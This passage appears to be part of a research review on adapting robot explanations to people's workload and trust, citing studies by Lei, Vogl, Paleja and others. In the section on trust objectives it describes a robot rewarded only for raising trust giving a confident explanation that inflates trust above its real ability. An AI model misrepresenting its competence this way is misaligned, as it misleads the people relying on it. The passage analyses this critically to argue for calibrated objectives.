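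Adding trust as a second hidden state makes the observations harder to interpret. A quick yes could come from a teacher who has attention to spare or from one who trusts the robot and has stopped checking. The simple controller would assume that neither teacher is busy and give both the full list, even though the second isn't reading it. To tell them apart, the robot would need another observation, such as where the teacher is looking or how often they catch errors the robot makes on purpose.

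Workload is also hard to estimate. Vogl and colleagues describe body signals, such as heart rate and pupil size, as noisy and different for each person. Their system instead used a model that calculated workload from the tasks on the screen over the last 10 seconds and the next 5. When pilots chose their own handovers, the model's average workload estimate was higher, but the pilots' own workload ratings during the task were lower. Neither difference was significant, but a controller using the model might have made the opposite adjustments to one using the ratings.

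In a bachelor's thesis, *Using Human Workload to Adjust Agent Explanations in Human-agent Teamwork*, Lei (2022) tested an artificial teammate that adjusted its explanations to an estimate of the person's workload. The explanations covered the teammate's confidence, its reasons and what would have happened otherwise. People trusted the teammate more and took more of its suggestions, but the adjustment had no detectable effect on how smoothly they worked together or how well the team did.

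### More trust or better-calibrated trust

The adjusted explanations improved trust and acceptance, as Lei measured them, but made no difference to team performance. A controller does whatever its objective rewards, so a designer has to choose beforehand which of these measures the objective should reward.

A controller designed only to increase trust would probably have shown everyone in Paleja and colleagues' study the decision tree, although novices built faster with the short phrase and experts with no explanation. People saw the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, and those who saw only the robot's own plans also trusted it more.

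The riverbed mission shows a more serious problem. When the shortcut worked, the robot's explanation prevented an undeserved loss of trust. When quicksand blocked the way, the explanation turned out to be wrong, because the river had not fully dried up, but until then it had kept trust just as steady. After the failure, trust in the robot that had explained itself fell by no more than trust in the silent one. By the end, people's trust in a robot that had explained itself and failed did not differ significantly from their trust in one that had stayed silent and succeeded (p = .138). An objective of steady or rising trust would reward the correct and incorrect explanations equally.

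A calibrated objective would penalise the gap between trust and ability, for example with the score −(trust − ability)². Suppose the mug robot handles the laptop properly on 30% of trips, but its teacher's trust is 60%. A confident explanation would raise trust to 80%, while admitting that it has few examples with laptops would lower trust to 40%. A robot rewarded only for raising trust would give the confident explanation, but one with the calibrated objective would admit to having few examples, because that leaves a squared gap of 0.01 instead of 0.25.

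To use this objective, the robot needs an accurate estimate of its own ability. If it wrongly gives the laptop almost no weight, it will rate nearly all of its trips as good and estimate its ability at perhaps 95%. It will then choose the confident explanation to calibrate trust to that inflated estimate. The robot needs an outside check on its performance, such as a sample of trips that the teacher judges before seeing any explanation. The made-up controller avoids scoring trust by aiming for correct feedback, but it needs figures for how accurate people's corrections are after each kind of explanation.

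None of the five experiments above provides such figures. Paleja and colleagues measured building time, Vogl and colleagues measured performance on cockpit tasks, and Kox and colleagues measured trust, workload and barrel counting. Lei tested teamwork, and LeMasurier and colleagues asked viewers for their opinions. No robot in these experiments learned a reward function from what people told it.

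Some of the studies described earlier measured what the robot learned, but they didn't isolate the effect of adjusting explanations to the person. Merker and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of explanation. The scouts in the map game adapted their full explanations to users' satisfaction, but no group received fixed full explanations. To test how adjusting explanations affects feedback, researchers could assign people a set of preferences to teach, vary how busy a second task keeps them, and compare the rewards robots learn with adjusted and with fixed explanations.
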